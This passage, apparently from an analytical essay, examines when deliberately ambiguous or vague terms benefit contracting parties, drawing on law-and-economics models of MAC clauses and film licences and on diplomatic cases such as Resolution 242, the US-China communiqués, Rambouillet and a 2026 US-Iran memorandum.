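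Parties may also worry that insisting on detail looks like distrust. Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai describe an experimental study in which participants trusted each other less, and later cooperated less, when their contracts had more clauses or more specific language. They warn that the effect may be weaker in real business, where people can see detailed drafting as ordinary caution and leave the arguing to their lawyers.

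The study measured the effect of detail, so it is weak evidence about people who have openly disagreed. Dropping the argument about streaming could seem like goodwill. But each party could take the other's silence as a concession, and then feel cheated when the broadcaster starts streaming or the owner objects.

### Hoping that the question never comes up

Parties who expect never to reach the disputed part of a contract have good reason to leave it unresolved. Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai cite a 2013 World Intellectual Property Organization survey in which respondents said only 2 percent of their technology agreements had led to litigation or another formal procedure such as arbitration. If the owner and the broadcaster agreed that they faced a 2 percent chance of a dispute, and were right, leaving the term open would save them $110,000.

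That figure is probably too low for two parties who have argued about a term before signing, because they presumably run a higher risk of dispute than average. The survey did not measure how ambiguous the agreements were, and respondents said that licences led to disputes more often than other technology agreements did.

Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai also discuss a 2011 Florida case, *MDS v. RAD*, in which the parties knowingly put off a question. While negotiating a licence for a medical device, they discussed an additional unit that nobody had yet developed. The licensor wrote that it wanted a final deal as soon as possible and that including the unit could add several months to the talks. The parties left it ambiguous whether the licence covered the unit. Several years later, when the technology had become very important, they went to court over that question.

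The court refused to void the licence and called the matter "an unforeseen and unrealized future contingency". The parties had discussed it, so "unforeseen" is a strange description, though they may not have foreseen how valuable it would become. Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai do not mention either side taking a position on the new unit before signing, so this is closer to an open term than to deliberate ambiguity. The case does show that a party can have a strong reason to avoid settling a point even when the lawyers' fees are small, since the licensor expected to lose months.

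### Which contracts and terms suit ambiguity

Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai, who use "ambiguity" broadly, identify three features that make a contract more likely to benefit from some ambiguity: it lasts a long time, the parties depend on each other and cooperate closely, and the deal or its market is complex and uncertain. They think intellectual property licences often have all three.

A longer contract generally weakens the case for deliberate ambiguity, because a known disagreement has more time to cause trouble. Suppose there is a 1.5 percent chance each year that streaming becomes an issue. Over five years the chance is about 7 percent, just under the break-even point of 7.5 percent. Over ten years it is about 14 percent, and the parties should settle the question before they sign. Length does favour leaving unforeseen matters out of a contract, because the parties would have to look further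 ahead to cover them.

Close cooperation helps more, since parties who need each other often resolve disputes without going to court. If the owner and the broadcaster could count on settling theirs for $200,000 in total, they should leave the term open unless the chance that it mattered was above 75 percent. Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai note that licensors of television programmes often help to adapt them for local audiences, and that many licensors receive a share of the licensee's revenue. A film owner who hands over a finished film for a fixed fee has much less of this to rely on. (High litigation costs may also have an advantage, because they discourage weak claims.)

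Uncertainty is a good reason to wait if the parties will learn something useful in the meantime. The owner and the broadcaster may not know what streaming rights will be worth in five years, and they might find it easier to agree on a price once they know. But the ambiguous wording doesn't oblige them to negotiate then, so whichever of them thinks it has the better reading can refuse and wait for a court to decide.

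Even in a contract with all three features, Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai would allow ambiguity mainly in peripheral terms. They judge how peripheral a term is by how likely the question it covers is to arise, how soon, and how much it would matter. In a software licence for a company's internal use, who owns new programs that the company builds from the software is usually a peripheral question. The response time for technical support is usually peripheral too, since it makes little difference whether help arrives in two hours or four.

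They classify the platform on which a broadcaster may show a programme as a core matter, which counts against leaving it ambiguous in the film licence. The question comes up as soon as broadcasting starts. The broadcaster has to know that it may use its chosen platform, and the owner has to know whether the fee is high enough. They therefore think the parties should define terms such as "free TV" and "IPTV" clearly. They also think courts should be less tolerant of ambiguity in core terms, and might even refuse to enforce the contract.

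This is right for a broadcaster that already streams every film it buys. Streaming is almost certain to matter in that case, and leaving the term open would cost the two parties about $1.85 million if they agreed about the odds. It is less clearly right for a broadcaster with no streaming service and no plans to start one, because cable is the core of that deal and streaming may never come up.

Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai add that losing a deal over a core matter is not inefficient. If the parties can't agree on the essence of the bargain, perhaps they shouldn't make it. But the film licence could be worth having for cable alone, and then losing it over streaming would be a waste. The obvious solution is to license only cable at a lower fee and leave streaming for a separate deal. The parties have a good reason to sign the ambiguous version only if they have tried this and failed.

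## When a vague or incomplete term works better than a precise one

In the calculations so far, a lawsuit is only a cost, which parties risk because agreeing on a term's meaning now would cost them more. In *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, Choi and Triantis (2010) argue that this cost can be useful because it deters people with weak cases from suing. A clause that is expensive to enforce may therefore give better incentives than a fairly accurate one that is cheap to enforce.

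Choi and Triantis's main example is the material adverse change (MAC) clause, which lets the buyer withdraw if the target's business seriously worsens. Lawyers could define "material" with a number, such as a 15 percent fall in quarterly earnings. Commentators have urged them to be more precise since the attacks of September 2001, but the typical clause still contains no figure, and some agreements expressly exclude a fall in the share price. The usual explanation is that vague wording saves drafting costs. Choi and Triantis find this unconvincing for deals worth billions, because a threshold is easy to write down and a court can check it at almost no cost. Some practitioners they cite give a slightly different reason, that the two sides may expect a difficult and perhaps fruitless argument over the number.

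### A precaution worth $10 million

Suppose a company is worth $100 million to a buyer and $80 million to the seller. Between signing and closing, a shock such as the loss of important customers will halve both values unless the seller spends $40 million on things like customer relations and staff morale. If she spends the money, the buyer gets a company worth $100 million and the joint gain is $60 million, compared with $50 million if she spends nothing and the shock occurs. The investment therefore adds $10 million, but the parties can't simply require it in the contract, because proving in court whether the seller had made it would cost too much.

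Choi and Triantis assume that both sides can see whether the shock has happened, and that courts order the buyer to close when the contract requires it. They also assume that the seller makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, at the start and in any later renegotiation, so she can charge whatever the company is worth to the buyer.

If the buyer has to close whatever happens, the seller gets the same price whether or not she invests her $40 million, so she doesn't invest it. The buyer foresees this and pays only $50 million.

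A precise clause could let the buyer leave if some indicator, such as the share price or reported earnings, comes out low. Suppose the indicator is right 75 percent of the time and costs a court nothing to read. At a price of $100 million, a seller who invests keeps $60 million. Even if the indicator wrongly comes out low, the buyer gains nothing by leaving, because the company is worth what he agreed to pay. If she doesn't invest, there is a 75 percent chance that he can threaten to leave, and she has to cut the price to $50 million. There is also a 25 percent chance that the indicator misses the shock and he has to pay in full. She can therefore expect

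0.75 × $50 million + 0.25 × $100 million = $62.5 million

This is more than $60 million, so she doesn't invest. She would invest only if the price were at least $103.33 million, and the buyer won't pay that for a company worth $100 million. The paper prints the inequality backwards, but its threshold is correct. The precise clause fails only narrowly, because at a price of $100 million an indicator with 80 percent accuracy would have been enough.

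Under the vague clause, the buyer may leave after a "material adverse change", and a court decides whether there has been one. Choi and Triantis assume that the court is less accurate than the indicator, deciding correctly only 60 percent of the time, and that a trial costs each side $25 million. Suppose the seller hasn't invested and the buyer walks away. If she sues, she has a 40 percent chance of getting $100 million for a company that is now worth $40 million to her. That chance is worth $24 million, $1 million less than the trial would cost her, so she doesn't sue and has to accept $50 million. She does better by investing and keeping $60 million. The buyer knows this and agrees to pay $100 million without a trial.

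| Contract, at a price of $100 million | Seller who invests keeps | Seller who doesn't invest expects | Joint gain that results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer must always close | $60 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| Buyer may leave if the indicator is low | $60 million | $62.5 million | $50 million |
| Buyer may leave after a "material adverse change" | $60 million | $50 million | $60 million |

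The vague clause gives the best result, but the threat of a lawsuit matters less in this example than it seems to. A seller who had invested wouldn't sue either. The company would still be worth $80 million to her, so winning would gain her only $20 million, and a 60 percent chance of that is worth $12 million. Choi and Triantis acknowledge this in a footnote. She is protected because the buyer has no reason to leave, which follows from the assumption that she dictates any new price. On the same assumptions, a clause that let the buyer leave for any reason would also have made her invest.

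Vagueness becomes more useful if the buyer has some bargaining power. If he could leave for free, he could wait until the seller had spent her $40 million and then offer barely more than $80 million. A $60 million fee, payable if he left without a valid reason, would give her a believable threat to sue. Her chance of winning the fee would be worth $36 million if she had invested, which is more than the cost of the trial, and $24 million if she hadn't, which is slightly less.

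### How expensive a lawsuit has to be

If $60 million is at stake and the court is right 60 percent of the time, a vague clause separates the two kinds of seller only if a trial costs each side between $24 million and $36 million. If a trial costs more than that, no seller sues, so the buyer can leave the deal, whatever has happened to the company.

If a trial costs too little, every seller sues. Suppose it cost each side $10 million in the first example. Even the seller who had let the shock happen could then credibly threaten to sue. The buyer would face his own legal costs and a 40 percent chance of having to pay $100 million for a company worth $50 million, so he would agree to pay up to $80 million for the company to avoid the trial. The seller would then do better by neglecting the company than by looking after it, and her incentive to invest would be even weaker than under the precise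 clause.

Choi and Triantis call the range fairly broad, but it requires each side to face costs of 40 to 60 percent of the amount in dispute, so together they must be prepared to spend roughly the whole amount. It is unlikely that either side's costs in the two-day United Rentals trial came near 40 percent of what it stood to lose. But Choi and Triantis also count indirect costs, such as damage to a company's reputation and managers' lost time, which could be large in a case like that.

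A more accurate court would widen the range of costs that work. If the court were right 90 percent of the time, the seller with the weak case would expect only $6 million from suing and the seller with the strong case $54 million, so any cost of suing between those figures would deter only the seller with the weak case. Greater accuracy therefore helps this kind of clause work, unless it also makes trials too cheap.

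The parties can also adjust the stakes or the costs in the contract. If a trial costs $10 million, setting the fee at $20 million again means that only a seller with a strong case will sue, because it expects to win $12 million, while a seller with a weak case expects $8 million. Making the loser pay both sides' costs has a similar effect. Under that rule, a $60 million dispute deters only weak cases when each side's trial costs are between $20 million and $45 million. The contract can also raise the cost of a trial by requiring a stricter standard of proof, or lower the cost of resolving a dispute by sending it to arbitration, if that is cheaper.

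To set these terms well, the drafters would need to estimate the cost of a trial, the amount at stake and how often the court will be right. Thomas's objection that nobody can reliably forecast the costs of future disputes applies here too. In the first example, an error of just over $1 million in the cost of a trial would make the weak seller sue.

### When only the seller knows what the company is worth

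Choi and Triantis also use vague clauses to solve a problem that arises before signing. Suppose some companies are worth $100 million to the buyer and $70 million to their sellers, while others are worth only $60 million and $50 million, and the buyer can't tell which kind he is being offered. If sellers can signal quality only through the price, the buyer has to turn down four out of five offers at $100 million, or sellers of the weaker companies will ask for $100 million too. With a clause based on the 75 percent indicator, he has to turn down only one in five.

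With the vague clause, the buyer can accept every offer. He learns the truth before closing, and a seller who has misled him then has a 40 percent chance of gaining $50 million in court. That chance is worth $20 million on average, but a trial costs $25 million, so she has no reason to mislead him by asking for $100 million.

The vague clause works much less well when the buyer still can't tell at closing whether the shock has happened. In this example, a shock leaves the company worth $50 million to the seller and nothing to the buyer, so the deal should then be dropped. Sellers of sound companies prove it by suing, which costs each side $15 million. The buyer still has to refuse about 95 percent of their settlement offers, because otherwise sellers whose companies had suffered the shock would also sue in the hope of settling. The average loss is $11.3 million with the vague clause and $11.88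 million with the indicator, so the indicator would do better if trials cost somewhat more. If the contract made the seller spend $10 million on her case before the buyer spent anything, and they could renegotiate at that point, the average loss would fall to $6.3 million.

### Other reasons to leave a term loose

*Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis 2006) compares a contract for a widget weighing ten pounds with one for a widget of "merchantable quality". The parties to the first contract choose the test when they sign, while the second leaves a court to decide later which facts show that a widget is merchantable, and its weight may be only one of them. The parties should choose the test themselves if they know more than a court will, and leave it to the court if the right test depends on events that haven't happened yet. Four years earlier, Triantis had treated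 the cost of litigation as something to keep down, but the parties pay for the court's work only if a dispute arises and they fail to settle it.

The two theories lead to different advice when disputes become cheaper to resolve. Scott and Triantis would expect parties who agree to cheap arbitration to use more vague terms. Choi and Triantis's theory implies that cheap arbitration could bring back weak claims that the expense of a trial would have deterred. Both may be right, but about different terms. A clause for events that nobody can describe in advance benefits from a cheap tribunal, while a clause meant to control conduct that the other side can't prove may need an expensive tribunal.

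Bernheim and Whinston (1998) argue in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* that when a court can't verify some part of the performance, it is often best not to specify other parts that it could easily verify. One benefit, as Rasmusen summarises it, is that a party who would otherwise be open to exploitation can use the missing term as a threat. Suppose the film's owner has promised to help with publicity, and no court could measure how hard she tries. The licence could say how often the broadcaster must show the film. If it doesn't, the broadcaster can respond to half-hearted publicity by showing the film less, which gives the owner a reason to make an effort. This is a theoretical result that holds under certain conditions, and it doesn't show how often real contracts meet them.

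A later theory paper, *More is Less*, finds a drawback to settling a point in the contract, even one that the parties can foresee and describe. A clause about one event leaves less to argue about if that event happens, but it also becomes a reference point when the parties negotiate about something else. If the licence set a fee for streaming, the broadcaster might treat that fee as the fair starting point for showing the film on aeroplanes, even though it makes much less sense for that use.

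Robert Scott suggested in 2003, in *The Theory of Self-Enforcing Indefinite Agreements*, that some loose agreements work because the parties keep them without a court. He drew on laboratory experiments in which many but not all people returned fair treatment even when selfishness would have paid better. He also analysed a sample of lawsuits over indefinite contracts. Ben-Shahar (2004), in *'Agreeing to Disagree'*, cites that sample as evidence that courts still refuse to enforce many such contracts. The experiments make it plausible that people will honour a vague promise to a partner who treats them well. The lawsuits can't show how often they do, because agreements that both sides keep don't reach court.

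### Evidence from real contracts

Vague terms are common. Scott and Triantis cite a review of contracts that public companies filed with the American securities regulator. The review found "best efforts" in 627 of them, "commercially reasonable efforts" in 425 and "reasonable best efforts" in 345. Lawyers negotiate over these variations at length, though it isn't clear that courts treat them differently.

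Vague wording in MAC clauses has also survived calls to replace it. Choi and Triantis cite a survey by the law firm Nixon Peabody in which the share of agreements that left "material adverse change" undefined rose from 1 percent to 7 percent in a year. But the share that counted events which "would reasonably be expected to" have a material adverse effect fell from 52 percent to 15 percent, possibly because sellers wanted more certainty. A 2009 study by Macias suggests that the clauses affect the premium buyers pay, so the parties apparently take them seriously.

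These figures fit the screening theory, but they also fit more ordinary explanations. Lawyers, for example, may keep standard wording because changing it makes more work for everyone immediately, and they may get no credit if the change prevents a dispute years later. Scott and Triantis admit that it is hard to tell how far parties consciously plan for litigation when they choose between vague and precise terms. A direct test would compare how often sellers sue when their companies have suffered a shock and when they haven't. But researchers would need to know which companies had suffered one, and the theory is about cases in which outsiders can't easily find this out.

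Evidence about courts is in some ways more troubling for the theory. Litigation can discourage weak claims only if the result depends partly on what happened. Alan Schwartz studied a sample of cases about "best efforts" clauses and found that courts generally accepted any effort above zero from a distributor. A court that does this rewards a lazy distributor as much as a hard-working one, so the cost of suing can't separate the two. Some other courts require reasonable diligence, and others require the effort that a company would make to sell its own product.

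### Do these gains extend to two rival meanings?

A court applying a vague MAC clause asks what happened to the company, which the seller usually knows and can partly influence. With the film licence, the court has to decide what "television" meant when the parties signed. Nothing the broadcaster does afterwards changes that meaning, so the prospect of a trial can't encourage it to promote the film well. Neither side has hidden knowledge of what the word means, since each has told the other its reading.

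Suppose the streaming rights are worth $10 million and the two readings are equally strong. Each side expects $5 million from a trial, so both will go to court if it costs each of them less than that, and neither will if it costs more. No cost would lead only the deserving side to go to court. If trade usage gave the owner a 70 percent chance of winning, a cost per side between $3 million and $7 million would deter only the broadcaster. But the parties could have checked trade usage before signing and avoided the risk.

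The other benefits of vagueness mostly depend on things that the film parties lack:

- Scott and Triantis value the court's hindsight, which is little help in choosing between two existing meanings.
- The result in *More is Less* holds when the parties agree about how to divide the gains fairly, and the owner and the broadcaster disagree about who owns a large part of them.
- Reciprocity works badly if each side thinks it is behaving fairly and the other is not, which is likely once the broadcaster starts streaming.

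Deliberate ambiguity can still screen out weak claims. Vagueness and rival meanings often occur in the same clause, and Choi and Triantis remark that uncertain wording helps deals go through because each side can see what it wants to see. Suppose the seller of a company thinks "material" means a lasting fall in earnings, the buyer says one bad quarter is enough, and they leave the word as it is. A careful seller who invests has no bad quarter and wins under both readings, while a careless seller who doesn't invest has one bad quarter and wins only under her own. If a court is equally likely to choose either reading and $60 million is at stake, the careless seller expects $30 million from suing and the careful one expects $60 million. If suing costs an amount between those figures, only the careless seller is discouraged.

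Ambiguity works in the company example because the seller can protect herself under both readings by doing what both parties want. In the film example, the parties can protect themselves only if the broadcaster doesn't stream the film and the owner doesn't sell the streaming rights to anyone else. Leaving the rights unused helps neither of them unless it eventually pushes them into a deal. Even in the company example, writing down the buyer's reading would have caught every careless seller without a trial. The ambiguous version is worth having only if the seller would have refused to sign the clear one.

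An ambiguous term might also serve as the kind of threat that interests Bernheim and Whinston. The owner could overlook some streaming as long as the broadcaster promoted the film well, and object if the promotion stopped. The legal scholar Claire Hill describes a similar motive in business deals. A party may keep a "strategic handle", a position it can argue in court later, because the other side would have rejected it in negotiations. This gives one party a good reason to prefer ambiguity to losing the argument, but it is a weaker reason to think that both gain, because each party's handle is a risk to the other. Choi and Triantis make the same objection to the claim, popular among deal commentators, that a vague MAC clause improves both sides' bargaining power.

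### Holding each party to the other's terms

Ben-Shahar's theory about how courts should fill gaps may be more useful to the owner and the broadcaster than the theories about incentives. It covers parties who tried to agree on a term, failed, and left it "to be agreed". Courts usually either supply a reasonable term or refuse to enforce the deal. Ben-Shahar would let either party enforce it, but only with the missing term set as favourably to the other side as is reasonable.

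Suppose a landlord and a tenant have agreed on everything except the rent, and similar properties cost between $3,000 and $5,000 a month. If they left the rent out just to save effort, a court should choose a typical figure, perhaps $4,000. If the landlord drafted the lease and could easily have stated the rent, the court might set it at $3,000 to encourage clearer drafting. If they tried to agree and couldn't, the court sets the rent at $5,000 when the tenant sues and $3,000 when the landlord sues. Either way, the defendant has no grounds to object, because it gets the best rent it could reasonably have hoped for.

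Ben-Shahar relies on court decisions, not on data about how parties behave. In *Ontario Downs v. Lauppe*, a 1961 California case, a seller agreed to sell 16 acres of a 450-acre property for $50,000, with the location to be settled later, and then backed out. The court refused to pick a reasonable plot, but it allowed the buyer to enforce the sale for whichever plot the seller chose. Similarly, when a contract leaves the payment terms open, some courts let the buyer enforce it by offering the full price in cash immediately.

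Under this rule, he writes, an incomplete contract is equivalent to two complete ones, and each party may enforce only the one that favours the other. The film licence already looks like two complete contracts. The broadcaster could enforce the one without streaming, and the owner could enforce the one with it. A court wouldn't have to decide whose reading prevails, and neither party would have to perform under a reading it had rejected before signing.

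The fit isn't perfect, because Ben-Shahar's parties each keep a veto over the missing term, and neither the owner nor the broadcaster claims one. It can also be unclear who is enforcing the contract. If the owner refuses to deliver the film and the broadcaster sues, it gets the film for cable only. But if the broadcaster already has the film and starts streaming it, the owner has to sue. The broadcaster will say that its own reading should apply because she is the one suing. She will answer that she is enforcing her copyright and that the broadcaster is relying on the licence. Her answer seems better, because the broadcaster needs permission to stream, but then she wins on streaming in both situations.

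Ben-Shahar also argues that the rule would make partial agreements safer to rely on. Under section 20, either party might escape the whole licence by pointing to the disagreement about streaming. Under his rule, a party could keep the cable deal by conceding streaming to the other side.

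## How diplomats write texts that each side can read its own way

Ben-Shahar's rule, section 20 and Posner's approach in *Colfax* all need a court to apply them. Governments also sign wording that they read differently, but they often have no court to turn to. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity. CIE, an educational organisation concerned with Israel, defines it as adopting an expression ambiguous enough for both parties to accept, which typically lets them agree without giving up their original, contradictory positions. The owner and the broadcaster used the word "television" in the same way.

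People generally credit the term to Henry Kissinger, the American national security adviser and later secretary of state. A Nixon Foundation interview with James Sebenius, who co-wrote a book about Kissinger's negotiations, presents it as one of the ways Kissinger worded texts to break an impasse. The practice is much older than the term. Pehar, in *Diplomatic Ambiguity*, quotes an eighteenth-century manual in which François de Callières warned that obscure treaty terms give a pretext to anyone who wants to resume a war. Kissinger once complained that the Soviet Union used its opponents' language in a distorted sense to make them hesitate.

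Constructive ambiguity differs from a vague treaty standard. The law of the sea gives ships a right of "continuous and expeditious" transit through international straits (Libman 2026, *The U.S.-Iran MOU and the Future of Maritime Shipping*). Two governments may disagree about whether a ship that stops for three hours is still in transit, but they have roughly the same idea of what the words require.

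Constructive ambiguity also differs from strategic ambiguity, the usual term for keeping one's intentions unclear. A commentary from the American think tank CNAS (2018) defines strategic ambiguity as an attempt to unsettle enemies or competitors by making outcomes uncertain. For example, the United States has long avoided saying whether it would defend Taiwan against an attack. One government can do this alone, without an agreed text. Strategic ambiguity stops working once the other side learns the real plan, whereas constructive ambiguity can survive even if each side knows exactly how the other reads the text.

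### An article missing from the English text

In June 1967, Israel captured territory from Egypt, Jordan and Syria. That November, the United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242, which the British ambassador, Lord Caradon, had put forward. The English text calls for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", without "the" or "all" before "territories".

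The Arab states and the Soviet Union wanted a complete withdrawal, while Israel and the United States wanted room to revise the old borders. Pehar points out that the resolution also relies on two principles that seemed hard to reconcile: states may not acquire territory by war, and they have a right to live within secure and recognised borders. The text is so short that it doesn't say who should act first or which areas might be open to revision.

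The French text says "des territoires occupés", and since "des" is a contraction of "de les", the natural translation is "from the occupied territories". France's delegate told the Council that the French text was equally authentic and left no room for doubt. Defenders of Israel's reading answer that the Council had negotiated over the English draft, and that French often needs an article where English does not, so "des" need not mean "all". They have a point about French in general, but "de territoires occupés" would have been grammatical and closer to the English.

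The Council's debate shows that both sides knew about the disagreement. Before the vote, India's delegate said that his government understood the text to require withdrawal from all the territories. Caradon neither accepted nor rejected this reading, replying that only the resolution would bind anyone and that its wording was clear. After the vote, the Soviet delegate endorsed India's reading, while Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, replied that the resolution did not contain what had been deliberately left out of it.

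### "Acknowledges" in English and Chinese

A government can also mention another's position without adopting it. In the 1979 communiqué establishing diplomatic relations with China, the United States "recognizes" the People's Republic as China's sole legal government, but only "acknowledges the Chinese position" that there is one China and Taiwan is part of it (quoted in The Japan Times' *Beijing flubs art of ambiguity in Nobel affair*, 2010). According to the article, the two countries might otherwise have failed to agree on diplomatic relations.

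The Chinese text of 1979 uses one verb, *chengren*, in both places. It can mean acknowledge, admit, recognise or agree. The Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 had also said "acknowledges" in English, but its Chinese text used *renshi dao*, which is closer to "is aware". A reader of the later Chinese version could therefore conclude that the United States had accepted China's claim to Taiwan, and Beijing has treated the communiqué as a commitment to its one-China principle. Washington says it only took note of the claim. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, told a Senate committee in 1979 that the English text, with the word "acknowledge", was the binding one for the United States.

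The American negotiators may not have noticed the change of verb when they agreed the 1979 text. But they had reason to know that it might happen, because Australia's communiqué with China in December 1972 had also used "recognises" and "acknowledges" in English and *chengren* for both in Chinese. By 1982, after Christopher's testimony, both sides must have known about the change, yet a third communiqué that year used the same English and Chinese verbs again. The ambiguity was therefore deliberate from then on, whether or not it had been in 1979.

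The United States gave Taiwan its assurances orally instead. In July 1982, its unofficial representative, James Lilley, conveyed President Reagan's six assurances to Taiwan's leader in person, so there was no official written text to translate or compare with the communiqués.

### "The will of the people" in Kosovo

A third technique is to name the basis for a future decision without saying how the decision will be made. In February 1999, Serb and Kosovo Albanian delegations met at Rambouillet, near Paris, to discuss the future of Kosovo, then a province of Yugoslavia. The Albanians wanted a referendum on independence after three years. The Serbs insisted that nothing should change without the consent of every signatory. The mediators proposed an international meeting that would settle Kosovo's status "on the basis of the will of the people", among other considerations.

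The Albanian delegation asked for the word "referendum" and then for "explicit will", but the mediators refused both. According to Pehar, the Americans privately assured the Albanians that the clause meant they could hold a referendum, and the Russian mediator protested when he found out. The Albanians then put their reading in a written declaration. The Austrian mediator, Wolfgang Petritsch, later told Serbia's president, Milan Milutinović, that the drafters had deliberately left parts of the text open to do justice to two incompatible positions. He suggested that the Serbs state their own reading in a side letter, but they never sent one.

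Each delegation knew the other's position, but they never both signed. The Albanians accepted the draft in March, the Serbs rejected it, and NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March. Pehar thinks a different article may have been a bigger problem for the Serbs, because it made the foreign head of the civilian mission the final authority on what the agreement's civilian parts meant. The Serbs could have signed under their own reading of "the will of the people", but someone they didn't trust would have had the power to overrule it.

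### What the law of treaties does with such wording

The main rules on reading treaties are in Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. Courts also treat these rules as customary law, so they apply to states that never joined the convention. Mortenson, in *The Travaux of Travaux*, sets out the first two articles, which an interpreter would use roughly as follows:

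1. Article 31 starts from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter also takes account of later agreements and of later practice that shows the parties agree on a meaning. A term has a special meaning if the parties intended one.
2. Under Article 32, the interpreter may use the negotiating records (often called the *travaux préparatoires*) to confirm the result. She may also use them to determine the meaning if it is still ambiguous or obscure, or if the result is absurd or unreasonable.
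3. Article 33 covers treaties in several languages. Each authentic text has equal authority unless the parties agree otherwise, and the interpreter presumes that they all mean the same. If a difference remains after the first two steps, she adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts, having regard to the treaty's purpose.

Resolution 242 is not a treaty, and lawyers dispute whether the China communiqués are, but the rules of treaty interpretation are still a useful guide. The English version of 242 is compatible with complete or partial withdrawal. If the French version requires complete withdrawal, only that meaning fits both texts, and Article 33 supports the Arab reading. If "des" leaves the extent of withdrawal open, the texts don't conflict and Article 33 doesn't settle the question. The resolution's purpose doesn't settle it either, because its two principles support different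 readings.

The same method is even less useful for *chengren*. The Chinese can mean either that the United States accepts the Chinese claim or that it only acknowledges it, while the English can't easily mean acceptance. The meaning they share is therefore the American one. But if each government says that its own language governs, they have not accepted Article 33's premise that the two texts have equal authority.

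A side letter would have had limited effect in Kosovo. Under Article 31, a document that one party writes is part of the context only if the other parties accept it as related to the treaty. If the Albanians had refused to accept a Serb letter, the letter would have been good evidence that the two sides disagreed, but it would not have decided what the text meant.

### Negotiating records that show a disagreement

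Mortenson argues that the drafters who agreed on the convention in 1969 expected interpreters to consult negotiating records in any serious dispute. They repeatedly rejected proposals to limit their use to ambiguous or absurd texts, even though they knew that negotiators might slip self-serving statements into the record and that some states would have better access to it than others. On this account, many lawyers are wrong to think that the convention gives the records a subordinate role, and that an interpreter who finds the text clear should not let them change her mind.

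This debate matters less for deliberate ambiguity than it seems to, because even the strict view allows use of the records once the text is ambiguous. But like the film parties' emails, the records may show only that the two sides disagreed, as in the debate on Resolution 242. The records can still matter a great deal when a court thinks the text is clear enough without them.

This happened when Qatar sued Bahrain in the International Court of Justice over islands and other territory. A draft agreement of 1990 had allowed "either of the two parties" to bring the case. At Bahrain's request, the final Arabic text said "the two parties", and Bahrain argued that this required them to go to court together. The Court nevertheless decided in 1995 that Qatar could sue alone. Judge Schwebel dissented, relying heavily on the change of wording. Mortenson lists the decision among those that plausibly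 played down evidence of intent in favour of a strained "clear" meaning. If the film's owner had struck out "including streaming", she would want the court to give that deletion the weight Schwebel gave Bahrain's change.

### Can a tribunal find that states agreed only on words?

The Vienna Convention has no equivalent of section 20. A state can withdraw its consent because of an error only if the error concerns a fact or situation that the state assumed to exist, and only if the circumstances should not have alerted it to the error. A government that knew how the other side read a term has made no such error. Under Article 33, an interpreter must adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts, and the article has no provision for finding that there is none. A tribunal with jurisdiction would therefore normally choose a reading, as Posner would.

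A court could also decide that the words commit nobody to very much. In 1975, the Greek and Turkish prime ministers announced in a communiqué that the International Court should resolve their dispute over the Aegean continental shelf. Greece took this as permission to sue immediately, while Turkey thought the two countries first had to agree on how to submit the case. In 1978 the Court found no immediate commitment in the communiqué, so it could not hear the case. This is probably as close as a court will come to finding that two governments agreed only on words. As with the film licence, though, such a finding favours one side, in this case Turkey.

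Most disputes of this kind never reach a judge, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have consented, and states that can't agree on a clause are often unwilling to let someone else choose its meaning. Posner's parties gamble on how a tribunal will rule. Governments without a tribunal gamble on other things, such as a change in public opinion or in their own strength before the question becomes urgent.

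Governments also have more to lose from a finding of no agreement. A court can undo the film licence by working out a reasonable price for the cable broadcasts. Undoing a ceasefire could lead to more fighting, and undoing the 1979 communiqué would have left the United States and China without the basis on which they had opened embassies. Two such governments may be better off with a text that both can claim to follow than with a correct ruling that they never agreed.

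### Pehar's defence and the advantage of the stronger party

Pehar defends ambiguity against the view that it is mainly an instrument of power. Readers of an ambiguous clause know which meanings it might have but can't tell which one it does have. He compares the clause to a question written as a statement, which readers can answer only by learning more, forming new beliefs or making their existing beliefs more coherent. He borrows the scholar James Der Derian's definition of diplomacy as "mediation of estrangement", a way for parties who have grown apart to deal with each other. An ambiguous clause can do this by temporarily meeting incompatible demands. He thinks a better theory of ambiguity could help reduce and prevent conflict, but he only outlines one.

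Pehar's defence is attractive when the two sides are still willing to change their minds. It works less well when both have already decided what the text means, as the owner and the broadcaster have with "television". The defence would apply to them only if they treated their readings as opening positions and kept talking.

Many critics say that ambiguity helps the stronger party, and some mean that it lets the stronger party deceive the other. Fred Iklé, who wrote about negotiation, thought that the ambiguous Yalta agreement of 1945 had made it harder for the United States to oppose the Soviet takeover of Poland. Pehar reconstructs this argument as describing a trick that works only if the victim sees just one meaning, so it doesn't cover cases where each side knows the other's reading. It may not cover Yalta either, because Averell Harriman, who advised Roosevelt, recalled that the president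 knew about the ambiguities and didn't mind them as long as he could offer his own interpretation.

The 1993 Oslo declaration between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization contained ambiguities that its drafters had left in on purpose to make an agreement possible. The psychologist Herbert Kelman argued that these helped the stronger party, which was better placed to resolve them in its own favour. His objection is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on deception.

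Resolution 242 fits this pattern fairly well. Israel already held the land, so as long as the two sides disagreed, it could act on its own reading by staying where it was. According to his foreign minister, Egypt's President Nasser said in 1969 that he would keep negotiating under the resolution only for appearances and to please the United States. Shulman had noticed the same advantage in factories, where an employer's view prevails if the arbitrator declines to rule. In both cases the advantage comes from controlling what is in dispute, and the side in control is usually, but not necessarily, the stronger one.

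Kosovo supports a harsher version of the objection. An aide to the American secretary of state reportedly said that the only purpose of Rambouillet was "to get the war started with the Europeans locked in". Pehar thinks the referendum clause served this plan by giving the Serbs a reason to refuse while letting the Americans say they had promised nobody independence. One official's remark, reported second-hand, is weak evidence of a government's aims. But the clause that let the mission's head interpret the agreement shows how a text can allow two readings and still make one much safer to rely on.

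### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The United States and Iran signed the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding in June 2026 to end the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on 28 February. The political scientist Michalis Kontos called the memorandum an attempt at constructive ambiguity that threatened to rekindle the tension, according to a Cyprus News Agency report, *Η "εποικοδομητική ασάφεια" συμφωνίας ΗΠΑ-Ιράν αναζωπυρώνει εντάσεις* (Χριστοφή, 2026).

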